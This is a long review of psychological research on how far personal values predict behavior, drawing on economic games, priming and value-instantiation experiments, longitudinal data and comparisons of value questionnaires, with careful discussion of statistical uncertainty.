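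If Karin's weights are .4 for her partner and .7 for the cause, contributing is worth 16.5 to her, and she should contribute no matter what Leo does. If Leo's weights are .2 and .3, contributing is worth only 7.5 to him, and he should keep his money. Someone who wants to end up with more than others may give the partner's money a negative weight. Sagiv and colleagues expected values to work in roughly this way, by changing how much the payoffs are worth to a player and therefore which choice is rational.

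The players, 46 Israeli business students, first marked their probable choice on a seven-point scale, from keeping the money to donating it, and then made a final decision. Those who prioritized universalism and benevolence contributed more, and those who prioritized power, achievement and hedonism contributed less. Personality traits did not predict contributions.

With 46 people, a correlation has to reach about .29 to be statistically significant, so any significant result will look fairly strong. An observed correlation of .40 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from .12 to .62. The contrast with traits is also less certain than it sounds, because a correlation of .32 would be significant and one of .25 would not, although they hardly differ.

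Other small studies found similar results, however. *Relationships between personal human values and social value orientation* (Nezlek, 2024) reviews an experiment by Schwartz with 90 students and one by Tao and Au with 257. In both, students who valued universalism and benevolence were more generous or cooperative, and those who valued power and achievement were less so. The results for other values varied. Conformity was associated with cooperation in Schwartz's experiment but not in the paired charity game, and hedonism made no difference in Tao and Au's experiment.

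### Whether players have to think of their values first

Sagiv and colleagues presented the second game, the group charity game, as a competition. The 81 students who gave more priority to benevolence over power still contributed more. This relation was stronger when the researchers had prompted students to think about their values beforehand, and those students explained their choices by values that were important to them and relevant to the game.

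So the relation doesn't seem to require reminding people of their values, but a reminder strengthens it. The size of the difference is uncertain, because in a sample of 81 people with half reminded, the correlations in the two halves have to differ by about as much as .60 and .20 to be significantly different. Tao and Au found the same effect in their larger sample. In *Subliminal Influence on Generosity*, Andersson, Miettinen and colleagues (2016) briefly flashed prosocial words, which raised charity donations by about 10 to 17 percent among people with strong universalism values.

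Games record behavior accurately, but they don't remove all bias, because answering a value questionnaire beforehand reminds participants of their values. A student who has just declared that she wants everyone to be treated equally may give away money to avoid contradicting herself, when she might have kept it if nobody had asked about her values. Measuring values weeks before the game would make this less likely.

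### Acts that serve opposite values

Values are not related to choices in every game. In *Personal Values and Pro-Social Behaviour in Strategic Interactions*, Lönnqvist, Wichardt and colleagues (2013) combined all 41 samples in which they had measured both values and choices for real money, with 1,289 people in China, Finland, Germany, Israel and the West Bank. Thirty-nine of the samples were unpublished, which is an advantage because journals tend to publish experiments that find an effect.

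The participants played three games:

- In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players each decide whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse.
- In the **trust game**, an investor sends some money to a trustee, the experimenter multiplies it, and the trustee decides how much to return.
- In the **ultimatum game**, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything.

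Lönnqvist and colleagues call an act value-expressive if it suits one value or several compatible ones, and value-ambivalent if it suits conflicting values. In a separate study, 56 people played the dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money and the other has no say. What each choice costs players who meet only once helps explain how the researchers classified the choices.

| Choice | What it does to the player's own earnings | Class |
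|---|---|---|
| Cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma | Always lowers them | Value-expressive |
| Returning money in the trust game | Always lowers them | Value-expressive |
| Giving money in the dictator game | Always lowers them | Value-expressive |
| Sending money in the trust game | May raise them, if the trustee returns enough | Value-ambivalent |
| Making a generous offer in the ultimatum game | May raise them, since the responder may refuse a low offer | Value-ambivalent |
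| Refusing an offer in the ultimatum game | Lowers them, but costs the proposer money too | Value-ambivalent |

Values, and universalism in particular, predicted the value-expressive choices but not the value-ambivalent ones. This may be because people can make the same value-ambivalent choice for different motives. In a trust game, for example, an investor might have 10 euros, and the experimenter triples whatever she sends to the trustee. If she sends everything and the trustee returns half of the 30 euros he receives, she ends up with 15. She may send the money because she wants the trustee to have it, or because she wants the extra 5 euros. Refusing a low offer in the ultimatum game can likewise express a belief in equality or a determination not to let anyone get the better of you.

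Such motives can cancel out, as in an imaginary experiment where 200 investors must send either all their money or none. Half put universalism before power, and the other half do the reverse. In each half, 50 people see sending as a kindness and 50 see it as a bet.

| | See sending as a kindness | See sending as a bet | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put universalism first | 35 of 50 send | 15 of 50 send | 50 of 100 send |
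| Put power first | 15 of 50 send | 35 of 50 send | 50 of 100 send |
| Correlation between putting universalism first and sending | .40 | −.40 | 0 |

Values affect the choice in both columns, but a researcher who looks only at the last column will conclude that they don't matter. Now suppose the same 200 people play as trustees. They can't see returning money as a bet, because the game ends with their decision. If they all see it as a kindness, 70 of the 100 who put universalism first will return money, compared with 30 of the other 100, and the correlation between putting universalism first and returning money will be .40.

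Opposing effects can also cancel only partly. If three-quarters of the investors saw sending as a kindness, 60 of the 100 who put universalism first would send money, compared with 40 of the others, and the correlation would be .20. This could also explain some of the weak correlations for everyday acts.

A zero correlation doesn't prove cancellation, because the result would be the same if values had no influence. Investors have to guess what the trustee will do, and their guesses may matter more than their values. Expectations influence players even in the prisoner's dilemma, where *The added value of perceived values* reports that players tended to cooperate more when they learned that their partner prioritized self-transcendence values. Researchers could test for cancellation by asking investors how much they expect to get back. Among those who expect nothing, universalism should predict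 how much they send.

Some evidence also counts against drawing the line where Lönnqvist and colleagues did. In *Cooperation across multiple game theoretical paradigms is increased by fear*, people played many games for real money. Those who sent more in the trust game and made better offers in the ultimatum game also tended to give more in the dictator game and to charity. Trust game transfers and ultimatum offers therefore seem to reflect some ordinary generosity, even if they are ambivalent. Refusals in the ultimatum game were associated with punishing other players rather than with the generous choices, so there is a stronger case for treating refusals separately.

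Lönnqvist and colleagues had gathered their 41 samples between 2007 and 2010, so results they already knew may have influenced the distinction. They did expect values to predict giving in the dictator game, and values did so among the 56 players, but that is a small sample for such an important test.

### Larger and more recent studies, without the money

Two recent studies compared people's answers to Schwartz's questionnaires with their social value orientation, which is how they usually divide rewards between themselves and another person. Despite its name, social value orientation is not a value in Schwartz's sense. Researchers infer it from a series of choices, which were hypothetical in both studies.

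In *Personal Values Associated with Prosocial Decisions*, Heilman and Kusev (2020) gave 63 Romanian adults the 57-item PVQ and then a task with six main questions. Each question offered nine ways to allocate payoffs to oneself and another person. The answers are converted into an angle that measures how much weight someone gives the other person. If Karin gives herself 80 points on average and the other person 65, subtracting the midpoint of 50 from each leaves 30 and 15, so her angle is arctan(15/30), or about 27 degrees. Angles between about 22 and 57 degrees count as prosocial, and the range just below counts as individualistic. Forty-six participants were prosocial and 17 were individualists.

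Self-transcendence values correlated .26 with the angle, which is 7 percent of the variance. Someone in the upper half for self-transcendence would have about a 58 percent chance of being in the upper half for generosity. None of the other three broad groups of values had a significant relation with the angle, including self-enhancement, the group opposed to self-transcendence. But the confidence interval around .26 runs from .02 to .48, so the study shows little more than the direction of the relation. The participants also answered the value questions immediately before making their choices.

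In his own study, Nezlek gave 1,655 American students the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire and nine questions about dividing points between themselves and another person. A typical question offered 500 points each (the prosocial choice), 550 for the student and 300 for the other person (individualistic), or 500 for the student and 100 for the other person (competitive). He classified students by the kind of choice they made at least six times, and counted 1,151 as prosocial, 381 as individualistic and 123 as competitive.

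Individualists and competitors hardly differed in their values, so it is more useful to compare the prosocial students with everyone else. The differences between those two groups correspond to the following correlations.

| Value | Correlation with being prosocial |
|---|---|
| Universalism | .19 |
| Benevolence | .13 |
| Conformity | .09 |
| Hedonism | −.09 |
| Achievement | −.10 |
| Power | −.20 |

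If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of −.20 means that about 62 percent of the students who scored in the upper half on power were prosocial, compared with 77 percent of those in the lower half. Tradition, security, self-direction and stimulation made no significant difference.

Careless answers are unlikely to explain these low figures, because the students were very consistent. The prosocial ones made the prosocial choice in an average of 8.5 of the nine questions. Another possible explanation is that Schwartz's benevolence items refer to people one knows, while the other person in the task is a stranger. To test this, Nezlek added two items about being kind and trustworthy toward people in general. The new score predicted generosity no better, with a correlation of .13.

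Since nobody gained or lost anything, the students could easily present themselves as generous. Davis and colleagues (2023) tried to rule out this explanation. They asked 200 Canadian students how they would use a shared natural resource, and measured how much the students tried to make a good impression. After controlling for that, egoistic values still predicted competitive choices, and altruistic values still predicted cooperative ones. The study used a scale of environmental values instead of Schwartz's questionnaires, but it suggests that trying to make a good impression doesn't fully explain the relation between values and hypothetical choices.

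### Are the correlations lower than in self-reports?

The difference between the four-country study and Nezlek's study is small for universalism and much larger for power. In the four-country study, where self-ratings made up half of each behavior score, the three forms of universalism correlated between .25 and .40 with their acts, compared with .19 in Nezlek's study. The two forms of power correlated .43 and .49 with their acts in the four countries, but power correlated only −.20 with being prosocial.

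The studies also differ in how well they measured values, so the gap is not simply the amount by which people exaggerate in self-reports. Nezlek's power score came from two items and had a reliability of only .41. With a reliability of .77, the average for the 57-item version, the correlations would have been about −.27 for power and .22 for universalism.

The choice of acts also matters. Researchers picked the EBQ's acts to suit each value, but someone with no interest in power might keep money in a game because she is short of it that month. Most of these games also record a single kind of decision, whereas the EBQ averages several acts, and averaging usually gives a higher correlation.

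To measure exaggeration directly, researchers would have to observe what people do and also ask them about the same acts. For example, they could have people play several games, ask them a few months later how much they gave, and check whether their values correlate more strongly with the amounts they remember giving than with the amounts they gave.

### From the laboratory to daily life

Games played for money show that people's stated values are related to how they behave. In the paired charity game, a student who contributes loses 15 shekels to a partner who will never know who she was. The students who contributed reported different values from those who didn't.

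It is less clear how far this extends beyond the laboratory. Van Lange, Bekkers and colleagues (2007), in *From games to giving*, found that people who made prosocial choices in allocation tasks also reported more kinds of donations than individualists and competitors did. This supports a link between the tasks and ordinary generosity, but the donations were self-reported, which is the weakness the games were supposed to avoid.

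The stakes are also small, and someone who gives up $3.50 may not give up a weekend. Games between strangers don't show how people treat those close to them, so a player who keeps the money may still spend every evening caring for her father.

Games about dividing money can also test only some of the values, because they set self-enhancement against self-transcendence and give players few ways to express any others. Tradition and stimulation were among the best predictors of everyday acts but made no difference to the choices in Nezlek's study. The task gave players no custom to keep and nothing exciting to do, so this result does not show that the two values hardly matter.

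Finally, players in a game are told exactly what their options are and how each one will affect other people, which seldom happens in daily life. A man who would readily contribute his 15 shekels may walk past a neighbor struggling with her shopping because he is thinking about work, or because it doesn't occur to him that carrying a bag has anything to do with his values.

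## How an abstract value comes to guide a particular act

A value can guide an act only if it comes to mind and the person sees the act as a way of serving it. Even then, an obstacle or an opposing value may prevent the act. A man who knows he ought to carry his neighbor's bag may keep walking because he is late for work and would rather impress his boss. Psychologists have studied these conditions by changing one of them and recording what people then do or intend to do. Such experiments can also help show whether values cause behavior, which correlations between questionnaire answers and acts can't show alone.

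### Bringing a value to mind

Most people don't think about their values while they shop or answer email. Researchers can bring a value to mind by priming it, which means giving people words related to the value in a task that seems to have another purpose.

Verplanken and Holland, in *Motivated decision-making* (2002), report six studies of how values affect choices. Priming environmental values made people pay more attention to environmental information and give it more weight, so that they chose, for example, a more environmentally friendly television. But this happened only among people who saw these values as central to who they were.

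Centrality in this sense differs from importance. A woman may sincerely rate protecting nature as very important without thinking of herself as an environmentalist. Researchers measure centrality with questions such as how well the concept of equality describes "you and your concerns". Nearly everyone rates most values as at least somewhat important, so centrality may better predict who will act on a value when reminded of it.

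Things other than words also led people to act on their values. People made choices that fit their values after acting against those values in an unrelated situation, perhaps to make up for the lapse. When Verplanken and Holland made people more self-aware, those who held altruistic values as central donated in line with those values. Reminders had a similar effect in the group charity game.

If values conflict in the way Schwartz's circle describes, priming one of them should also discourage acts that serve the opposite side. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values* (2009), tested this with students at Cardiff University in three experiments on observed behavior:

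- **Cleanliness.** Fifty-eight students unscrambled sentences containing words for security, self-direction or clothing. They then worked with a leaky pen and sticky crayons. They scored from 1 to 4, with more points the sooner they asked for another pen or used the wipes on the desk. (Cleanliness is one of the security items in the SVS.)
- **Curiosity.** Sixty students memorized words for security, self-direction or colors, then answered 48 quiz questions. The researchers calculated how many of the answers they didn't know they wanted to learn more about.
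- **Success and helpfulness.** A group of 107 students memorized words for achievement, benevolence or food. They had five minutes to find hidden words in a grid of letters, and then the researcher asked whether they would volunteer for up to two hours of unpaid research.

The table gives each group's average result. For the last experiment, the figures are in standard deviations above or below the average of all the students.

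| Behavior | After words for a value that favors it | After neutral words | After words for an opposing value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanliness, from 1 to 4 | 3.21 (security) | 2.84 | 2.30 (self-direction) |
| Unknown answers they asked about | 46% (self-direction) | 36% | 24% (security) |
| Hidden words found | +.71 (achievement) | −.17 | −.54 (benevolence) |
| Time volunteered | +.85 (benevolence) | −.13 | −.73 (achievement) |

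All the differences were in the predicted direction. But in the first two experiments, the two groups that saw value words differed significantly only from each other, not from the group that saw neutral words, so we can't tell whether security words made students cleaner or self-direction words made them more careless. The third experiment gave clearer results. Students who had memorized achievement words found more hidden words and volunteered less time than those who had memorized names of food.

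In another experiment, Maio and colleagues measured how strongly 116 students saw themselves as better than the average student. Words for tradition, a value that includes humility, made students less inclined to deny faults such as being deceptive, while words for stimulation made them more inclined to deny them. Neither set changed how highly students rated themselves on good qualities.

These results fit the trade-off model, in which people do less of something when they care about the values it would harm. They would also be stronger evidence for it than the correlations are, because the researchers assigned students to the groups at random.

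### How far to trust the priming experiments

Psychologists have often failed to reproduce priming effects, and some of the effects at Cardiff are too large to believe. On average, students who memorized benevolence words volunteered about two standard deviations more time than students who memorized achievement words. If we picked one student at random from each group, the one from the benevolence group would have volunteered more about nine times out of ten.

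That difference is equivalent to a correlation of about .7, twice the average of .34 between stated values and matching acts in the four-country study. Errors in questionnaires and ratings explain part of the gap. Even so, memorizing a few words is unlikely to affect helpfulness so much more than a lifelong concern for other people seems to. The researcher also asked for volunteers himself, and if he knew which words the participants had memorized, his manner could have influenced them.

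Maio and colleagues took the hidden-word task from an earlier experiment by John Bargh and others, who had found that achievement words improved performance. Harris, Coburn and colleagues (2013), in *Two Failures to Replicate High-Performance-Goal Priming Effects*, tried twice to reproduce that improvement and found none. Their results make the effect Maio and colleagues reported, nearly a full standard deviation, harder to accept, but don't refute it, because Maio and colleagues used a longer priming task.

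Priming may still have some effect. *From Primed Concepts to Action* (Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, 2016) combined 133 studies in which people saw words before researchers measured their behavior. The average effect was about a third of a standard deviation, and the effect was larger when the words concerned goals that people valued. This is consistent with Verplanken and Holland's finding that priming works only for people who care about the value. But the average may be too high, since journals tend to publish studies that find an effect.

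A small effect would be very hard to detect in experiments of this size. With 20 people in each group, two groups have to differ by about .64 standard deviations to be significantly different, nearly twice the average effect in Weingarten and colleagues' analysis. The claim that priming a value also suppresses opposing behavior therefore needs to be tested in much larger samples before anyone can rely on it.

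### Seeing an act as an example of a value

Reminding someone of a value can't help if he doesn't connect it with what he is doing. In psychology, a value instantiation is a concrete act or situation that a person sees as an example of an abstract value. For many people, paying men and women the same is an instantiation of equality. In *Value Instantiations*, a chapter of Roccas and Sagiv's book, Hanel, Correa Vione and colleagues (2017) ask whether such examples are the missing link between values and behavior.

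People who agree on a value can still disagree about what counts as an example of it. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports that people in Turkey value equality as much as people in other European countries do, but support gender equality less. In most of those countries, people who care more about equality also support gender equality more, but in Turkey the relation is slightly negative. Predicting how Turks treat women from how much they value equality would therefore be less accurate than guessing.

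To see how common such differences are, Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe typical situations in which a value mattered. The study covered 23 values, and about 25 to 45 people per country described each one.

Some answers reflected local conditions. For protecting the environment, 62 percent of the Brazilians mentioned putting garbage in a bin, compared with 3 percent of the Indians. For creativity, 57 percent of the British participants mentioned art, compared with 6 percent of the Indians. Some Brazilians associated family security with electric fences, and Brazilians often described wealth as a good family life.

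But such large differences between countries were rare. People in the same country also gave very different examples. Only 14 examples, seven from Brazil and seven from the United Kingdom, came from at least half of the people who described a given value in their country. No example was that common in India, but many Indian participants wrote in English as a second language, and the researchers found some of their answers hard to interpret.

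A second study tested whether people could recognize examples they hadn't thought of. Hanel and colleagues gave 677 Brazilian and British students short descriptions of acts and asked which of six values each act served. The Brazilians chose the expected value significantly more often than any other answer for 94 of 138 acts, and the British for 110 of 137. British students rarely mention saving water when they think about the environment, for instance, but they understand the connection when they are shown it.

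The countries differed widely on only five acts:

| Act | Most common answer in Brazil | Most common answer in the United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Traveling | Pleasure (84%) | Freedom (75%) |
| Living one's own life and not following the crowd | Self-discipline (84%) | Freedom (83%) |
| Customer service | Social justice (61%) | Helpfulness (83%) |
| Keeping a good balance between work and life | Success (73%) | A varied life (79%) |
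| Being able to buy organic food | Not wealth (only 6% chose it) | Wealth (61%) |

The second row is the most surprising, because freedom and self-discipline are on opposite sides of Schwartz's circle.

The gap between recognizing examples of a value and thinking of them unprompted matters for behavior. A questionnaire such as the EBQ lists acts, but in daily life people have to notice the opportunities themselves. A student who thinks of recycling whenever he thinks of the environment may feel he has done his part and then take a short flight, although he would admit, if asked, that flying does harm. Hanel and colleagues suggest that campaigns should therefore connect the value to the acts that make the most difference instead of repeating that the environment is important.

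People differ in which acts they see as examples of a value, and this can also lower the correlation between the value and an act. Suppose caring about the environment correlates .50 with avoiding short flights among people who see the connection, and zero among people who don't. If each group makes up half the population and they are otherwise alike, the correlation in the whole population will be .25, even though the value has a considerable influence on half the people.

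### Typical examples and unusual ones

Some examples are more typical of a value than others, just as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. In *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (2009), Maio, Hahn and colleagues tested whether thinking about a typical example of a value makes people more likely to act on that value later in an unrelated situation.

In four experiments, participants considered how a company chose an executive. Some considered discrimination against women or a Black applicant, which British students see as typical violations of equality, while others considered discrimination against left-handed people or an applicant with an eye patch. In one story, female candidates made a poor impression because they had to give presentations in heels on cobblestones. In the matching story, left-handed candidates struggled because of where the lectern stood.

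Participants then divided points between members of their own team and another team, in what they believed was a separate study. Favoring their own team also helped them, because their points in a later game depended on what their teammates gave. A score of 0 meant they had treated the teams equally, and 72 meant they had favored their own as much as possible.

| Participants | Typical example | Unusual example | Score after typical example | Score after unusual example | Score with no example |
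|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 university students | Women | Left-handers | 34 | 54 | 55 |
| 60 high school students | Women | Left-handers | 13 | 30 | 43 |
| 60 university students | Black applicant | Applicant with an eye patch | 27 | 52 | 53 |
| 77 university students | Black applicant | Left-handed applicant | 23 | 36 | Not tested |

In every experiment, people divided the points more fairly after a typical example, although the difference was only just significant in the last experiment. An unusual example had no clear effect compared with no example. All participants, including those who saw no example, rated how important equality was to them before dividing the points, so merely bringing the value to mind doesn't explain the difference.

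The examples didn't change how important people considered equality, either. Maio and colleagues conclude that a typical example makes people readier to see the next situation as a question of equality. In the last experiment, participants who had read the typical example said they had cared less about their own success and their team's while dividing the points (4.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 6.2). This difference statistically accounted for the effect on the scores. But people reported these goals after dividing the points, so they may have been describing or justifying what they had done.

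It is also uncertain whether typicality itself made the difference, because the scale Maio and colleagues used to check typicality included questions about how serious and important the situation was. Students may take discrimination by race or sex more seriously than discrimination against left-handers, even if they call both unacceptable. An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing a familiar but trivial inequality with a rare but serious one.

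Within the groups, people who rated equality as more important didn't divide the points more fairly. The only significant correlation was .36, in one group, where people who valued equality more favored their own team more. The groups were too small, and their ratings too uniformly high, to show that the value has no influence. But a brief story about hiring affected the scores in all four experiments, while people's own ratings of equality didn't help predict who would be fair.

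These experiments show that a typical example can encourage fair behavior in a different situation. Hanel and colleagues also consider it likely that a value predicts typical acts better than unusual ones, but they leave that question for future research.

### When the same act can serve or harm a value

People may also disagree about whether an act helps or harms something they care about. Two parents who put their children's safety first may make opposite decisions about a vaccine because one thinks it protects children and the other thinks it is dangerous. In *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* (2019), Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues argue that such beliefs determine both the direction and the strength of the relation between a value and an act.

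They tested this with 1,724 people, most of them in the United States, who completed the 57-item PVQ and then read about three choices. They had published their hypotheses and planned sample size in advance, which makes it harder to present a chance finding as a prediction. Each participant read one version of each choice:

- An immigrant applying for a computing job had faced discrimination, or a former employee had accused him of sexual harassment.
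- A driver offering to share a ride was extremely careful, or he seemed to have been partying before the trip and kept stopping for energy drinks.
- The teacher of a training course expected students to trust her and memorize the material, or she welcomed controversial topics and asked challenging questions.

Other participants read a version without this information. The table shows how much people's intention to choose the option, measured on a seven-point scale, changed with each additional point on the relevant value.

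| Value and choice | Option described as serving the value | No such information | Option described as harming the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism (concern): hiring the applicant | +.52 | +.32 | −.39 |
| Personal security: sharing the ride | +.03 | −.70 | −.56 |
| Conformity to rules: taking the course | +.20 | +.21 | −.13 |

For two of the three choices, whether a value went with more or less willingness depended on the description. People who cared more about the welfare of everyone were more willing to hire a victim of discrimination and less willing to hire someone accused of harassment. When the driver was described as careful, valuing security no longer reduced people's intention to share the ride, but it hardly increased it either.

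This is less surprising than it may sound, because the descriptions changed the facts as well as people's beliefs about them. For example, riding with a careful driver is actually safer. Participants also reported only what they intended to do in imaginary situations.

Still, the result helps explain why a correlation found in one country may not hold in another. Ponizovskiy and colleagues cite research in which values and political orientation were related in opposite directions in formerly communist countries and in countries with no communist past. A voter who values security may support the right where she associates the left with upheaval, and support the left where she associates it with the order she grew up with. The value guides her vote in both cases, but a study that combined the two kinds of countries might find no relation.

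### Distant plans and immediate obstacles

A person who has thought of a value and sees what it requires may still not act, because the act takes time or money, or because something else matters more at the time. These obstacles are easier to overlook when the act is far in the future. Someone who cares about her friends may gladly promise to help one of them move next spring, but then think about her sore back and the traffic the evening before the move.

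Eyal, Sagristano and colleagues found this difference in people's intentions (*When values matter*, 2009). In two experiments, values predicted what people intended to do in the distant future better than what they intended to do soon. In a third, values predicted intentions for more distant situations, while considerations of feasibility predicted intentions for nearer ones.

Distance may matter because people think about remote events in general terms, and values are general goals. In *Values as Predictors of Judgments and Behaviors*, Torelli and Kaikati (2009) varied how abstractly people thought, rather than how far away the act was, and found that people's judgments and behavior matched their values more closely when they thought abstractly than when they thought concretely.

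The two articles suggest that studies of people's plans will overestimate how well values predict behavior. If a survey asks what people would do for a good cause next year, their answers will reflect their values more than their actions that year will. Even small obstacles can create this gap. In the phone study from Poland, what mattered to people during an activity depended more on the situation than on their general priorities.

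Imagining the distant future might also help people act on their values. Karlstad University's *Imagine the future helps us live more in line with our values* (2026) describes a study in which just over 1,000 people wrote about an imagined day, either far in the future or a few weeks away. Those who imagined the distant day felt more connected to their future selves and lived more in line with their values. If participants rated this themselves, the exercise may have changed how they saw their lives more than what they did.

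### Whether values come before behavior

If values cause behavior, people's values should predict what they do later, beyond what their earlier behavior predicts. Young and West tested this with the Glasgow pupils who reported their values and their substance use (smoking, drinking and drug use) at 15, and their substance use again at 18 or 19.

Each relation was measured as an odds ratio. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and an odds ratio of 1 means no relation. The table shows the ratios for pupils who scored one standard deviation higher on opposition to authority, typically the value most closely related to substance use at 15.

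| Behavior | At age 15 | At 18 or 19, before controls | At 18 or 19, after controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular smoking | 1.53 | 1.21 | 0.92 |
| Drinking on most days | 1.67 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| Weekly drug use | 1.64 | 1.52 | 1.33 |

After controls for background and substance use at 15, only two relations remained significant. One was the relation with drug use. About 13 percent of the young people used drugs weekly at 18 or 19, and an odds ratio of 1.33 would raise that to about 16 percent. The other was between a strong work ethic and smoking (odds ratio 1.21), contrary to the common assumption that traditional values protect young people.

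Young and West tested eight values against three behaviors, for a total of 24 relations. If none of these relations were real and the tests were independent, at least two would still come out significant about a third of the time. When they repeated the analysis with less severe measures, such as drinking weekly or ever having used drugs, no value predicted later use after they applied the controls.

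Earlier smoking predicted later smoking far better than values did. Pupils who smoked regularly at 15 had about 17 times the odds of smoking regularly at 18 or 19. Values may still have mattered, because controlling for earlier smoking also removes any influence they had before 15.

Another control may also have hidden some influence of values. The researchers controlled for whether pupils called themselves risk-takers, which they consider a good stand-in for stimulation and hedonism values. Even after the other controls, the odds of weekly drug use at 18 or 19 were 3.3 times as high for pupils who had said at 15 that this was very true of them as for those who had said it was untrue. But pupils who call themselves risk-takers are describing how they behave, so the measure is closer to a personality trait than to a value in Schwartz's sense.

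The study can't show whether substance use changed the pupils' values, because it measured values only once. A boy who smokes at 15 and keeps getting into trouble for it may come to resent authority. To compare the two directions of influence, researchers would need to measure values and behavior at both ages, then test whether earlier values predict changes in smoking better than earlier smoking predicts changes in values.

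### How far the evidence supports a causal claim

The best-supported causal claim is that the situation can change how far people act on values they already hold. When researchers randomly assign people to receive a reminder or an example, a later difference in behavior is unlikely to come from differences in upbringing or personality. The exact effects are uncertain, but more than one kind of experiment supports the claim.

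These experiments don't show that people who care more about a value act differently *because* they care more. The reminders and examples didn't give anyone new priorities, and in the equality experiments, behavior changed while the importance of equality stayed the same. We therefore can't use them to work out how much of the .34 correlation in the four-country study comes from values influencing behavior, and how much comes from behavior shaping values or from causes that affect both, such as a religious upbringing.

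A direct test would change people's values and then observe what they do. In the first experiment of their priming article, Maio and colleagues changed students' values but did not measure behavior. They showed the students made-up rankings of what others at their university valued most, along with a flattering description of people with those priorities. The students then ranked a different set of 16 values. Those who had seen self-transcendence values at the top moved other values of that kind up by an average of 2.3 places and self-enhancement values down by 2.6. Openness and conservation values hardly moved, as the circle predicts.

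In the 1970s, the psychologist Milton Rokeach developed a method of changing students' values by giving them feedback on how their classmates ranked values. Maio and colleagues cite many experiments that used it to change behavior as well as values, with some changes lasting more than six months. These experiments come closest to showing that changing a value changes behavior. But a student who learns what her classmates value also learns what they probably expect of her, so she might become more helpful to fit in, without caring more about other people. If the feedback had changed her values, she should also be more helpful in private and among people who don't know about the rankings.

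## Whether other value measures predict better

Nearly all the correlations described so far come from Schwartz's questionnaires. If those questionnaires measure values badly, people's values may guide their behavior more than the correlations suggest. Researchers have therefore compared Schwartz's questionnaires with others and tried to infer values from what people write or buy.

### Seven measures, three of them usable

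Psychologists were measuring values long before Schwartz. In 1931, Philip Vernon and Gordon Allport published a survey based on six types of people, such as the theoretical person, who seeks truth, and the economic person, who seeks usefulness. Hanel, Litzellachner and Maio (2018), in *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models*, gave 271 psychology students in Cardiff an updated version of this survey along with six other measures:

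- Rokeach's survey, in which people rank 36 values
- Ronald Inglehart's questions about materialism
- Geert Hofstede's survey of cultural differences
- the task that measures social value orientation
- the Basic Value Survey, based on the most recent of these theories, in which people rate 18 values such as health, pleasure and obedience
- the 57-item PVQ

The students also reported how often they did 20 helpful acts and 12 environmentally friendly ones. A third set of questions covered their recent mental health, which isn't a behavior.

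Four of the seven measures were left out of the comparison. The scores for the six types had reliabilities of .26 at most, and Hofstede's scores .29 at most. The two parts of Inglehart's scale agreed too little, and Rokeach's values were too closely correlated to use together as predictors. We therefore can't conclude that these measures predict behavior badly. If one of the six types correlated .50 with helping, a score with a reliability of .26 would correlate with it at only about .23. Hofstede designed his survey to compare countries, so its poor performance with individuals is not surprising.

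Hanel and colleagues compared the other three measures using the 236 students with complete data. The table shows the variance each explained.

| Measure | Helpful acts | Environmental acts | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ (19 values) | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Basic Value Survey (6 groups of values) | 6% | 8% | 3% (not significant) |
| Social value orientation | Under 1% | 2% | Under 1% |
| PVQ and Basic Value Survey together | 15% | 24% | 17% |

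The newer theory added at most one percentage point to what the PVQ already explained, and none of these gains was significant. The PVQ added 9 percentage points to what the Basic Value Survey explained for helpful acts and 16 for environmental ones.

These figures are adjusted for the number of predictors, because 19 values would explain about 8 percent of the variance among 236 people by chance alone. They still overstate how well these students' results would predict the behavior of other students. A standard formula suggests that such predictions would explain about 6 percent of the variance in helpful acts and 16 percent in environmental acts with the PVQ, and about 3 and 5 percent with the Basic Value Survey.

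The PVQ's lead in predicting environmental acts comes largely from one value, concern for nature, which correlated .48 with them and by itself accounts for 23 percent of the variance. One item for this value is "It is important to her to care for nature", while none of the 18 values in the Basic Value Survey mentions nature. The PVQ may have predicted these acts better simply because it includes items about nature. Hanel and colleagues acknowledge that the PVQ's wording may overlap more with the behaviors.

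Social value orientation, measured by how students divided points, predicted helping surprisingly badly. On a five-point scale of helpful acts, the students who divided points fairly averaged 2.70 and the others 2.68. Some of the acts may also appeal to people who want status. For example, having helped a stranger push a car correlated .25 with valuing dominance.

Other value measures sometimes predict behavior better than Schwartz's questionnaires. Hanel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the values in Gouveia's Basic Value Survey correlated slightly more strongly with behavior than Schwartz's did. In another study, Inglehart's measure was less reliable than Schwartz's but predicted outcomes such as church attendance more consistently.

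Another possibility is that the questions are good but averaging the answers loses information. *How your personal values change as you age* (Setionago, 2026) describes a study by Andrés Gvirtz and others in which 80,814 people answered 20 questions about specific values. The separate answers explained about 12 percent of the variance in age, compared with 4 percent for the four broad groups of values. Within benevolence, for instance, older people cared more about being attuned to others' needs but less about actively helping, so an average hid both differences. But these results concern age rather than behavior, and in Skimina's analysis of everyday acts, narrow values predicted single acts no better than broad ones did.

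### Values against personality traits

Skimina measured values and personality traits in the same 532 people, related both to the same 131 acts from the inventory of everyday activities, and found that values predict ordinary acts about as well as traits do. Traits tended to have the highest correlations with more individualistic acts, and values with acts related to life in society. Using both predicted the acts better than using either alone.

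This is possible because traits and values overlap only partly. Parks-Leduc and colleagues combined 60 studies and found consistent but generally modest relations between them. If a trait and a value each correlate *r* with an act and *s* with one another, together they explain

2*r*² / (1 + *s*)

of the variance. With *r* = .30, either one alone explains 9 percent. Together they explain 15 percent if they correlate .20 with one another, but only 11 percent if they correlate .70.

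Other results favor traits over values. Skimina and colleagues cite a study by Elleman and others that related the Big Five to 200 acts from the same inventory. The average of each trait's ten strongest correlations ranged from .18 for emotional stability to .36 for extraversion, compared with .11 to .27 for values in Poland. However, the Polish figures control for age and gender, which may explain some of the difference.

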